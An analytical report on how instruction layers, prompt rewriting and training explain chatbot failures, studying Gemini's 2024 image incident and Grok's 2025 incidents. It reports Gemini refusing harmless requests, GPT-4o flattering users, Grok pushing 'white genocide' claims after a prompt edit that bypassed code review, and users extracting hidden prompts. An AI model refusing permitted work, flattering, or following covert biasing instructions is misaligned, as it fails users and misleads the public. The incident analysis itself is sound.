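# System prompt and instruction changes as explanations for AI failures: Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2025

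## How instructions reach a chatbot, and what counts as a root cause

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's developer writes and places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how the system prompt takes precedence over what the user types and how most companies keep it confidential. One prompt can govern every conversation on a service, so editing a single sentence can change a very large number of replies on the same day.

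Developers have blamed such edits, and faults in the surrounding software, for chatbots' public failures. Three episodes drew particular attention. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced inaccurate historical images. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts. To judge the companies' explanations, readers need some knowledge of how text moves through a chatbot and how accident investigators determine causes.

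### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns a stretch of text into predictions of what comes next. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across huge collections of books, web pages and forum posts. After this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including abuse. Post-training then shapes its manner, values and refusals, largely through sample answers and through ratings from people or other models. These ratings can teach the model to flatter, because users may reward an agreeable answer over a correct one, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

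Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed until the developer installs a new version. The context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, changes from one request to the next. The system prompt usually comes first. Ordinary software, or pipeline code, assembles the rest by filling in the date and fetching earlier posts or search results. It also calls the model and handles the output. xAI keeps a public collection of prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot, the account that posts public replies on the social network X. The files are templates, with blanks for code to fill and passages that code can switch on or off, so the text reaching the model depends on the software as well as the file.

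Pipeline code can therefore cause a failure by itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a fault in its programming assistant. Engineers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change did not alter the model's weights or the wording of any instruction.

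Some products add prompt rewriting, in which one model edits or expands the request before another model receives it. A user of an image generator might type "a harbor at dawn" and get a picture generated from a forty-word prompt about light, boats and camera angle that the user never saw. The system prompt, any appended instructions and the rewritten requests together form the instruction layer.

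Filters come last, though some also screen inputs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that check inputs and outputs, slower ones that re-examine flagged cases, and periodic reviews of the logs. These catch only some problems. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

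### What the model reads before a public reply

The table shows a short context for a reply by the @grok bot. The wording is invented, and a real context would be much longer.

| Text in the context (invented) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| You are Grok, answering in public on X. Be brief. Check claims against the search results. | System prompt, from xAI staff |
| Date: June 3. Account asking: @pierwatcher. | Pipeline code, filling blanks in a template |
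| The ferry terminal closes in August. Gone for good. | A stranger's post, which began the thread |
| The mayor sold it to a cousin. Everybody knows. | A second stranger's reply |
| @grok is this true? | The user's message |
| Port authority notice: terminal shut August 4 to 29 for repairs. | A web page, from the search tool |
| Write one reply to the last post, in the same language. | Appended instruction, from xAI staff by way of pipeline code |

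The user typed four words, but the model receives all seven rows as one run of text, and a change to any row can change the answer. If the port authority's notice is missing, the only evidence is the gossip about the mayor. Even with the notice, the model may repeat the gossip if it isn't instructed to check claims.

Developers train models to rank these pieces by authority. In the scheme that Neumann and colleagues reproduce, system messages rank highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output, and finally material from tools such as web search. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow this ranking. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a car dealer's bot that researches an unrelated question because a user asked. The rank of the strangers' posts depends on whether the pipeline code passes them to the model as part of the user's message or as a search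 result.

A prompt edit works quickly because the pipeline code supplies the system prompt with each request, and the prompt is not stored in the model's weights. Once an engineer saves a new version and the servers load it, which can take minutes, the next reply follows the new text. Changing the weights commonly takes weeks, because engineers have to collect examples, run the training, test the result and move the new model onto the servers. Neumann and colleagues found changes to one of Grok's prompts dated July 9, 12 and 15, 2025.

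A system prompt can be changed quickly, which makes it a convenient place to fix a problem, whatever the cause. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users excessively. The company suspected a combination of changes to training, but it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. A fix made in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt caused the problem.

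### Triggers, conditions and the place where an inquiry stops

A trigger is the change that caused an incident to begin when it did. An underlying condition is a standing feature of the model, its testing or its management that let the trigger do harm. An underlying condition in the organization, such as a rule that lets one employee change a live prompt without review, is a management cause.

Safety engineers make similar distinctions. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) separates three levels of cause: the events that lead directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, such as a flaw in software design, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions, such as production pressure or poor control of changes. She observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. An edit shortly before a chatbot's failure is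 therefore unsurprising, and finding one explains the failure only at the first level.

Suppose a chatbot posts abuse the day after someone adds a line telling it to be blunt. The line is a cause, since without it the abuse would not have begun that day. But the line produced abuse rather than curtness because post-training had left the model prone to take bluntness that far. The line went live because nobody tested it, and nobody tested it because the company required no test. All of these explanations can be true at once. Which one investigators call the "root cause" depends on where they stop asking why, and Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that every search for causes after an accident relies on a practical rule for stopping.

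There are decent reasons to stop an investigation early, since someone has to end the harm today and removing the line from the prompt will probably do it. But an inquiry that ends at the first useful answer can miss the causes behind it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that hospital investigators often looked for a single cause, and that many of their analyses stopped at a human error without examining what led to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn that belief in one root cause gives an illusion of control while the same accident keeps happening.

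An organization investigating itself has a further reason to stop early. In *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, Wood and Allford (2025) give the example of a fire that began during welding. The technical lesson is to purge residues from the tank before welding. One level up, the site should have trained its staff to purge tanks properly, and above that, managers had assumed that purging was too simple to need much training. Wood and Allford write that inquiries by the site's operator typically do not reach that last level, because an organization has little motivation to criticize itself. Aviation sets a higher standard. Its investigators almost always study the chain of organizational decisions behind the technical failure, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

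Official forms also affect how fully a reporter explains the cause of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents has reporters first state only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes for a final report. On the template of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can record failures in the data, the model and the wider system.

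### A framework for AI incidents

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues published a framework that adapts methods from safety-critical industries to AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as browsers. Much of the framework applies to a bot that reads posts and searches the web. It sorts causes into three classes.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (roughly what this report calls pipeline code). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool, or a web page with false content or hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent noticed information, understood it, chose a course of action, or carried it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and system and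 contextual factors help explain why they happened.

A system prompt is technically part of the context, because the model reads it, but the framework classes it as a system factor because it is the same for everyone. In the invented ferry thread, the first and last rows are system factors and the gossip about the mayor is a contextual factor. If the bot repeats the gossip despite the port authority's notice, that is a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues concede that the boundaries between these classes are not sharp, and they advise using whichever class points to a remedy.

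They also list the records that would let an investigator test one explanation against another:

- Activity logs: system and user prompts, outside material that the model read, inputs and outputs of each software component, any written reasoning, the final replies, and timestamps.
- System documentation and access: change logs, the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.
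- Tool information: versions, permissions, errors, and what each tool returned.

Public incident databases contain almost none of this because they draw on news stories and voluntary reports. The records can also expire. When the framework appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules.

The framework lists Grok's "white genocide" replies as a case of a system prompt that encouraged bad behavior, and it relies on a statement by xAI for that classification. It also has no separate class for management. An investigator could fill in all three classes and still not know who approved an edit, or whether anyone had to. Sidhu and colleagues ask for records that would fill this gap, covering design changes after release, documented safeguards, and how decisions were approved.

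### One added line in two models

Even with perfect records, there may be no single answer to whether the prompt or the model caused a failure. In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, a developer adds the same line to the system prompts of two models and counts the bad replies.

| Bad replies per 10,000 (invented) | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 200 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 |

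Model A's bad replies rose from 1 to 200 when the line was added. Nothing else changed, so the line explains the increase. It cannot explain why model A now gives 200 bad replies and model B only 2, because both have the line. That difference comes from the models, perhaps from their post-training. A company can therefore be right that the new line caused the failure, and a critic can also be right that a sounder model would not have failed when given the same line.

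The line's share of the blame depends on the order in which the changes are made. Model B without the line gives 1 bad reply and model A with the line gives 200, which leaves 199 extra bad replies to divide. Adding the line first raises the count from 1 to 2, and swapping in model A then raises it to 200, so the line accounts for 1 of the 199, about half a percent. If the models are swapped first, the count stays at 1 until the line raises it to 200, so the line accounts for all 199. Averaging the two orders gives the line 100 and the model 99, but that near-even split comes from the decision to average, not from anything measured in either system. Of the 199 extra replies, 198 appear only when the line and model A are combined.

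The failure in this example could also have a management cause, such as inadequate testing. If the developer had read 200 sample replies from model A with the new line, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply would have been about 98%. On model B, the chance would have been only about 4%, so a developer who tested the line there and then released it on model A would probably have missed the problem until it appeared in public. After problems of its own in 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to its programming assistant's system prompt.

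### What ablation and replay can establish

An ablation removes one part of a system, such as one line of a prompt, and measures how behavior changes. Anthropic used this method on an instruction for its models to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests before its release on April 16, 2026. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in two models. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

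That result is good evidence about those models, with the rest of that prompt, on that evaluation, but generalizing much further would be rash. The earlier tests had found nothing, so the answer depended on what the engineers chose to measure. The company also said that the line caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, and removing lines one at a time can miss combinations. If either of two lines is enough to produce a behavior, removing just one changes nothing, so testing each line separately would miss both. An ablation of the prompt also doesn't explain why the model reacts to a line as it does. Explaining that requires comparing models or examining the training.

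A replay test runs a model again with an earlier prompt or context to see whether the behavior returns. If it does, the recorded text was enough to produce it in that model. Changing one element at a time, such as a stranger's post or an appended instruction, can then show which parts mattered. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence. If a given context produces a bad reply 2% of the time, a set of fifty replays has about a 36% chance of containing none.

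A failed replay is harder to interpret than a successful one. Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the faults that users reported, partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug that was clearing old reasoning. Even with the code, logs and models, they took over a week to confirm the cause. To learn who changed a prompt and why no review caught the change, investigators need change records and information from the people involved, because even a perfect replay would not show this.

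Outsiders may no longer have access to the version of the model that ran, and the published prompt may not be the one it received. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that xAI was updating its public prompt files by hand, and that a sentence blamed for that month's antisemitic posts appeared nowhere in their history. Anyone who used those files to try to reproduce the posts would have left out that sentence.

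## Gemini's image failures, February 2024

Google did not publish the instructions behind Gemini's image generator, so nobody outside the company could use them to reproduce the failures of February 2024. The public evidence consists of pictures users saved, a short explanation from Google, and some reporting on how the system worked.

### What users saw

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, at the beginning of February 2024. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). The images came from Imagen 2, a separate model that turns a written description into one.

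Around February 20, users of X began posting Gemini pictures that showed people of color in historical roles that white people had held. Requests for the US Founding Fathers, Vikings and German soldiers of the Second World War returned people of several races, and a request for a pope returned a woman. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported one user's complaint that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (DiResta) says that even people who explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers or a male pope got altered pictures. But when a reporter for The Verge requested "an American woman", two of the women in the results looked white, according to the copy of the article on downes.ca.

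Gemini also refused some requests outright. The essay *The Gemini Incident Continues* describes Gemini refusing to draw a white drill rapper on the grounds that the music was rooted in specific communities. It would, however, draw a female drill rapper with a gun.

On Wednesday, February 21, Google conceded that the pictures were "missing the mark", and on Thursday morning it paused the generation of images of people. The pause may have covered all images at first. A reporter who tried the service that morning could not get any, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*.

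### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, explained the failure on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and that a user who asks for a white veterinarian should get one. The Associated Press called his account a "partial explanation" in a story WSVN published as *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

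Raghavan did not mention a system prompt or any other written instruction. He used the word "tuning", which engineers apply to training that adjusts a model's weights, but also more loosely to adjusting a prompt or a filter's threshold. NPR, in a story on Michigan Public's site (2024), interpreted this as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The idea that Gemini failed because of its instructions therefore comes from evidence outside Google's account.

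He also described the Gemini app as separate from "our underlying AI models", which placed the fault in one product rather than in the models Google was selling to other businesses. Yet he attributed the refusals to a "model" that became too cautious "over time", without specifying whether he meant the chat model or Imagen 2. "Over time" is also puzzling, because a model's weights do not change while it is in service and the feature was only three weeks old. Either the caution had built up during rounds of training before the launch, or someone had changed the model, its instructions or its filters afterward.

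### Why developers diversify images of people

Image models learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and tend to reproduce whatever is most common there. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) cites a Bloomberg analysis of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which found that it portrayed chief executives as white men and rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. In their own tests, Baum and Villasenor asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be young, white and male. The detailed descriptions that the system had written for itself did not mention age, sex or ethnicity, so the image model had added those details.

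This kind of skew is easier to notice in a set of pictures than in a single one. If a model draws a white man for "a doctor" nine times out of ten (an invented figure), a set of four pictures will contain only white men about 66% of the time. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* pointed out that a chatbot with users all over the world usually does not know whom a given user wants to see, so offering several possibilities makes it more likely to satisfy them on the first try. Retraining the image model on better-balanced pictures would address the cause more directly, but it costs far more than adding a few words to a request.

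With DALL-E 2, OpenAI had apparently already taken the simpler approach of adding words to users' requests. In July 2022 it announced a technique for requests that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It did not explain the mechanism, but users soon tested it with the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got signs reading "black" or "female". The system had evidently added those words to the end of the prompt, and the image model had used them as the text of the sign.

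By the time of DALL-E 3, a language model was rewriting whole requests, and users could read the result. Baum and Villasenor found that the model expanded "a group of rich people" into a long description that began with "a diverse group". When they asked only for "rich people", the rewritten request did not mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it. Even when the description included "diverse", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone.

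Google's aim and the risk it carried were both common in the industry. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for depicting the Founding Fathers as racially diverse.

### From request to picture

*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's article in the online publication Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed description of Gemini's system, based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. By this account, the chat model detected a request for a picture and sent it to a smaller language model used only to rewrite such requests. The smaller model passed its version to the image model. The system checked the text for forbidden content before generating the pictures, then checked the pictures before showing them to the user.

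The table follows one request along that path. The wording of the rewritten requests is invented.

| Step | What happens to "a US senator from the 1800s" |
|---|---|
| Chat model | Recognizes a request for a picture and passes it on. |
| Rewriting model | Writes four versions: "a Black woman senator at a writing desk", "a Native American senator in a frock coat", "an Asian senator giving a speech", "a white senator with gray whiskers". |
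| Check on the text | Looks for self-harm, children and real people, and finds none. |
| Imagen 2 | Draws each senator as described. |
| Check on the pictures | Looks for the same forbidden content and finds none. |
| Gemini app | Shows the four pictures to the user. |

Solana's own example is an auto mechanic, whom the rewriting model turned into an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and so on. Those pictures are fine, but the same kind of rewriting produces errors for the senator prompt. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, sat in the Senate in the 1870s, but no woman did until 1922. To describe a plausible set of senators, a rewriting model would need to account for both facts and for roughly how rare Black senators were. The later checks would not catch a mistake, because they screen for forbidden content and not for anachronisms.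 A better image model can make such errors more likely to appear in the picture. Google had advertised Imagen 2 as following instructions more accurately than its predecessor, so it was more likely to draw whatever the rewriting model had added.

A crude rule of this kind would fail almost every time. If the rewriting model chose one of five ethnic labels at random for each picture, regardless of the request, the chance that all four senators came out white would be one in 625. This is consistent with how easily users reproduced the failure, often on the first attempt.

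According to Solana's account, Google had a "preamble" on diversity that ran to several pages, but the live system did not read it with each request. Another language model used the preamble to produce sample rewrites. Engineers then trained the rewriting model on those samples with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small number of additional ones. If this is right, both descriptions of the failure are correct. Google did tune a model, as Raghavan wrote, and that model did rewrite users' requests. The rewritten requests belonged to the instruction layer, but the rewriting behavior was stored in the model's weights. Deleting a sentence from the preamble would have changed nothing until engineers produced new samples and retrained the rewriting model.

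### The evidence for prompt rewriting

Google staff confirmed on the record only the purpose of the image generator's design. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its users around the world. He said Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests and "further tune" the system for historical ones. The company declined to answer The Washington Post's questions about the failure, according to the version of the Post's story that the Anchorage Daily News ran as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024).

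In the same story Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have ranked finished pictures higher if they showed darker skin. Added terms better explain the historical pictures. A ranking step can only choose among pictures that the image model has already drawn, and a model with skewed defaults would seldom draw a woman as a nineteenth-century senator. If it did so once in 200 pictures, only about 5% of batches of ten would include one.

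Users supplied more direct evidence. By at least one report, the old trick with the sign worked on Gemini too. A request for a historically accurate medieval English king with an unfinished sign produced a sign with the words "black African". Those words are hard to explain unless they were in the text the image model received. Users also got Gemini to print what appeared to be its hidden instructions, including one to specify different genders and ethnicities when the user had not. This is weaker evidence, since a chatbot can invent plausible instructions when pressed for them. The instructions are also hard to reconcile with Solana's version, in which the smaller model had learned to rewrite prompts this way. Google may have used both methods, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

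Solana's sources were anonymous and the article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, which is reason for caution about its claims on Google's motives and culture. The technical passage is more credible because it is specific, it resembles what OpenAI was visibly doing with DALL-E 3, and someone inventing a story to embarrass Google would hardly have needed a detail such as LoRA. Still, Solana published no document that confirms the design.

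Gemini very likely rewrote requests to diversify the people in its pictures. The exact words it added are unknown, and only one article supports the claim that the rule was trained into a separate model.

### Refusals and text answers

Prompt rewriting explains the historical pictures well but the refusals less well. A rewriting model of the kind Solana describes would have altered a request for a white man and passed it along, but users got a refusal with a written explanation.

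An instruction could still have played a part if the chat model read it. A request for a group of white people conflicts with an instruction to show a range of people, and this conflict might have triggered refusals in a model whose post-training had already made it wary of race. But a request for a group of Black people conflicts with the instruction just as much, and *The Gemini Incident Continues* reports that Gemini readily granted requests for people of other races. So either the instruction was more one-sided than Google described, or the model had learned in training to treat requests for white people differently. The essay calls Raghavan's explanation disingenuous, partly because he did not explain what caused the refusals.

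Google's engineers could have largely settled whether the diversity instruction caused Gemini's refusals by running the model with and without it. They could have counted refusals on pairs of requests that differed only in the race they named, but the company published no such test.

The disputed text answers are even further removed from the image system. After the pause, users turned to Gemini's written replies. When asked to compare Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's, Gemini replied that there was "no right or wrong answer", according to The Press and Journal. In a letter to Google dated June 3 (U.S. Senate, 2024), three Republican senators complained that Gemini had also refused to acknowledge that Hamas is a designated terrorist organization. *The Gemini Incident Continues* lists many lopsided cases, including one in which Gemini refused to give advice on mining Bitcoin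 but helped with a similar operation for Ethereum, a rival cryptocurrency. Some of these may have been flukes, since the same question could get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

Those replies involved neither Imagen 2 nor the image-rewriting step, so a rule about the ethnicity of people in pictures cannot have caused them. They might have come from separate instructions about controversial topics or from post-training that rewarded evasive answers. In Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), Reed Albergotti blamed "software guardrails" on top of the models and considered the models themselves sound, but in the same passage he attributed the trouble to errors in fine-tuning them. Google corrected several of the text answers within days, which is compatible with a change to instructions or filters. But, as with GPT-4o's flattery,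 the speed of a fix is weak evidence about the original cause.

### What Pichai and Brin said about the causes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on February 27 about "problematic text and image responses", a broader subject than Raghavan's post had covered. He said that the responses had shown bias and were unacceptable. He gave no cause but promised a review. He also listed remedies, including structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Most of these would change how Google tests and approves its products, which suggests that Pichai thought Google had more to fix than the wording of an instruction. Solana's sources said that the team had received warnings before the launch.

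Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a hackathon in early March, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." He mostly blamed insufficient testing, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*. Poor testing explains why Google released the feature with the fault, but not what caused the fault.

Brin discussed the text model separately. According to the transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*, he said Google had not fully understood why the model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. If one sentence in a system prompt had caused the lean, engineers could have deleted it and seen the lean disappear. Difficulty finding the cause is more typical of a problem that comes from training, where there is no single line to delete. But Brin was speaking informally and may not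 have known everything the engineers did.

Brin added that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model not yet in the public app, should show much less of the effect. People were testing 1.5 Pro outside the app, probably with different instructions, so any improvement could have come from the model or the instructions. Brin also estimated that Gemini had become at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. This figure probably describes only written answers to questions Google already knew to ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez presents it as progress against errors like the image failures, but in the transcript it follows directly from the discussion of text, and Gemini was not producing images of people at the time.

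### The return of images of people

In late February, Google expected to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*. Google did not announce the return of images of people until August 28, 2024, a little over six months after the pause. The restored feature used a new image model, Imagen 3, and was available first to paying subscribers using Gemini in English. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or any depiction of minors.

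Removing the diversity step would have brought back the skewed defaults that it was there to correct. An engineer could have fixed the problem in minutes only if all of it had come from a sentence in a live system prompt. Google needed a system that varied the people in open-ended requests, left specific requests unchanged and recognized when history limited the possibilities. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer in February that the problem was solvable but would take "a lot of work". If Solana's description is accurate, the work included retraining the rewriting model, and the refusals needed a separate fix.

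Google also had reasons to wait that were unrelated to the difficulty of the repair. Raghavan had promised extensive testing, another embarrassment would have hurt the company, and a new image model was on the way. The six-month delay is therefore only modest evidence that the fault lay in more than a prompt. Google brought the feature back with a different image model and after months of other changes, so even if the historical pictures in September had all been free of errors, outsiders could not have told which change had fixed them.

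## Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

In February 2025 and again in May, xAI blamed Grok's failures on changes to its written instructions that the company had not approved. Google never attributed Gemini's failures to a written instruction.

### The instruction of February 2025

Within days of Grok 3's release, X users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. In a separate post, he described the employee as a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture.

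According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the line was among Grok's search instructions, and reviewers reportedly missed it before a larger update went live. So xAI apparently had a review process by then. Babuschkin presented the prompt's visibility as openness, although the prompt included an instruction that Grok never display it.

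The instruction did not fully control Grok's answers. Euronews (2025) described an archived conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After xAI removed the instruction, Grok named Musk without hedging.

In April the answers changed again, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name anyone, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. The Decoder's later article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI maintained the prompt was the same as before. The company may have adjusted the models or some other part of the system, or the searches may have started returning different pages. When someone called on xAI to disclose its other means of control as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

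### Wednesday, May 14

"White genocide" here means the claim that white South Africans, particularly white farmers, are victims of systematic racial killing. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) called such claims misleading and frequently debunked. They were in the news that week because the United States was admitting white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the claims for some time.

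On Tuesday, May 13, Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses. The original poster said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

xAI later dated the change in the @grok bot's prompt to about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time. That afternoon the bot was bringing South Africa into replies about almost anything. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reproduces its answer to a question about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, which gave a statistic and then moved on to farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". The bot did the same when a user asked how often HBO had changed its name, and when another wanted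 a speech by Pope Leo XIV put in terms of the video game Fortnite. In a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, The Verge added a video of a cat drinking water.

Reporters could produce the replies on demand. The journalist Matt Novak wrote "is this true?" under a comedy writer's photo of a puppy and received an answer about South Africa, according to Crooks and Liars' *LOL White Supremacist Elon Musk Outed By His Own AI Bot* (2025). CNBC also replicated the behavior. Nobody published a count of how many of Grok's replies went wrong, and there were soon fewer left to count. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

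### xAI's statement

xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, May 15. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X, which had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's code review for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to the text quoted in TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025). xAI had reversed the change, and it promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

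xAI did not disclose the wording of the instruction, who added it, why, or how that person got around the review. Outsiders could not run a replay test without the wording. They also could not tell whether a junior engineer had found a gap in the software or a senior person had told others to skip a step, which would call for different remedies.

xAI did not identify who made the change, but it promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Many readers concluded that the company had blamed an employee, which is how *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* described it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

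The edit came within about a day of Grok contradicting Musk over the crosses. Gizmodo suspected that Musk made it himself, noting that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where his plane was about to land. It conceded that it had no proof, and that xAI workers might have seen Grok correct their boss and tried to bias it in his favor. The timing would fit equally well with an employee acting on personal conviction.

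### Why an instruction change is likelier than retraining

Grok answered a question about the name of a streaming service with a discussion of farm murders. No ordinary body of text would produce that reply, so Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* concludes that the subject must have come from the people who run Grok. But they could have added it in several ways, including further training.

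The speed of the change is some evidence against training as the cause. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a careful change to the weights would have taken much longer than this one, which someone had clearly rolled out in haste. If the crosses prompted the edit, there was no time for retraining. But a company can also train a model weeks in advance, switch to it in minutes and switch back just as fast. The sudden start and quick end therefore rule out training that began that week, but not the release of a model that xAI already had.

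The content of the replies is more informative. Guzdial argued that altered weights would have affected only relevant questions, such as those about South Africa. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech described an exception, in which faulty fine-tuning makes a model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. He expected this to make the model worse in general, but Grok showed little sign of that. It still addressed the question about Henderson before changing the subject, and when a user asked, it could discuss farm murders in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks. Text added to the context would give the model another topic to discuss without impairing its abilities.

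Riedl also mentioned amplifying the features inside a model that represent a particular subject. This fits the timing as well as a prompt edit does, because a developer can turn the adjustment on and off at will. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the features representing the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude model, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge whatever the question. However, it worked the bridge into its answers. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Grok more often dealt with the user's question first and then raised South Africa as a separate topic, in one case with the words "Regarding the South African context". Several of its replies also mentioned an instruction, which amplifying a feature does not require.

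xAI's own statement adds to this evidence. The company had a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared its model, but it also had to admit that someone had bypassed its controls, which is an embarrassing thing to invent. An instruction change was very probably the trigger.

### A line in the prompt or an inserted analysis

It is harder to establish where the instruction was placed. The simpler explanation is that someone added a sentence or two to the bot's system prompt, and the model tried to follow them while also answering the user. Guzdial and Riedl each thought this was probably what happened.

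Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, suggested that the instruction about South Africa reached Grok indirectly, as Landymore describes in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. In his account, a separate AI component, hidden from users, searches the web and X and writes a "Post Analysis" of the post in question. Pipeline code inserts this analysis into Grok's context, and Grok writes the public reply. Someone had given the instruction to the hidden component, so its analyses kept raising the subject, but anyone who asked Grok for its system prompt would find nothing unusual there. Fraser based this theory on a number of replies in which Grok itself referred to a "Post Analysis".

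| Observation | If someone added a line to the system prompt | If the "Post Analysis" carried the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Grok apologized for going off topic, then did it again | Expected, because the line comes with every request | Expected, because each request gets a new analysis |
| Different users got variations of one stock passage | Expected, because all replies follow the same line | Expected if the analyses were themselves repetitive |
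| Some replies referred to a "Post Analysis" | Expected only if the bot normally received one | Expected |
| Some replies said that Grok had instructions to accept the claim | Expected | Surprising, unless the analysis repeated the order |
| xAI said that someone had modified the response bot's prompt | The natural reading | Possible if xAI used "prompt" loosely |

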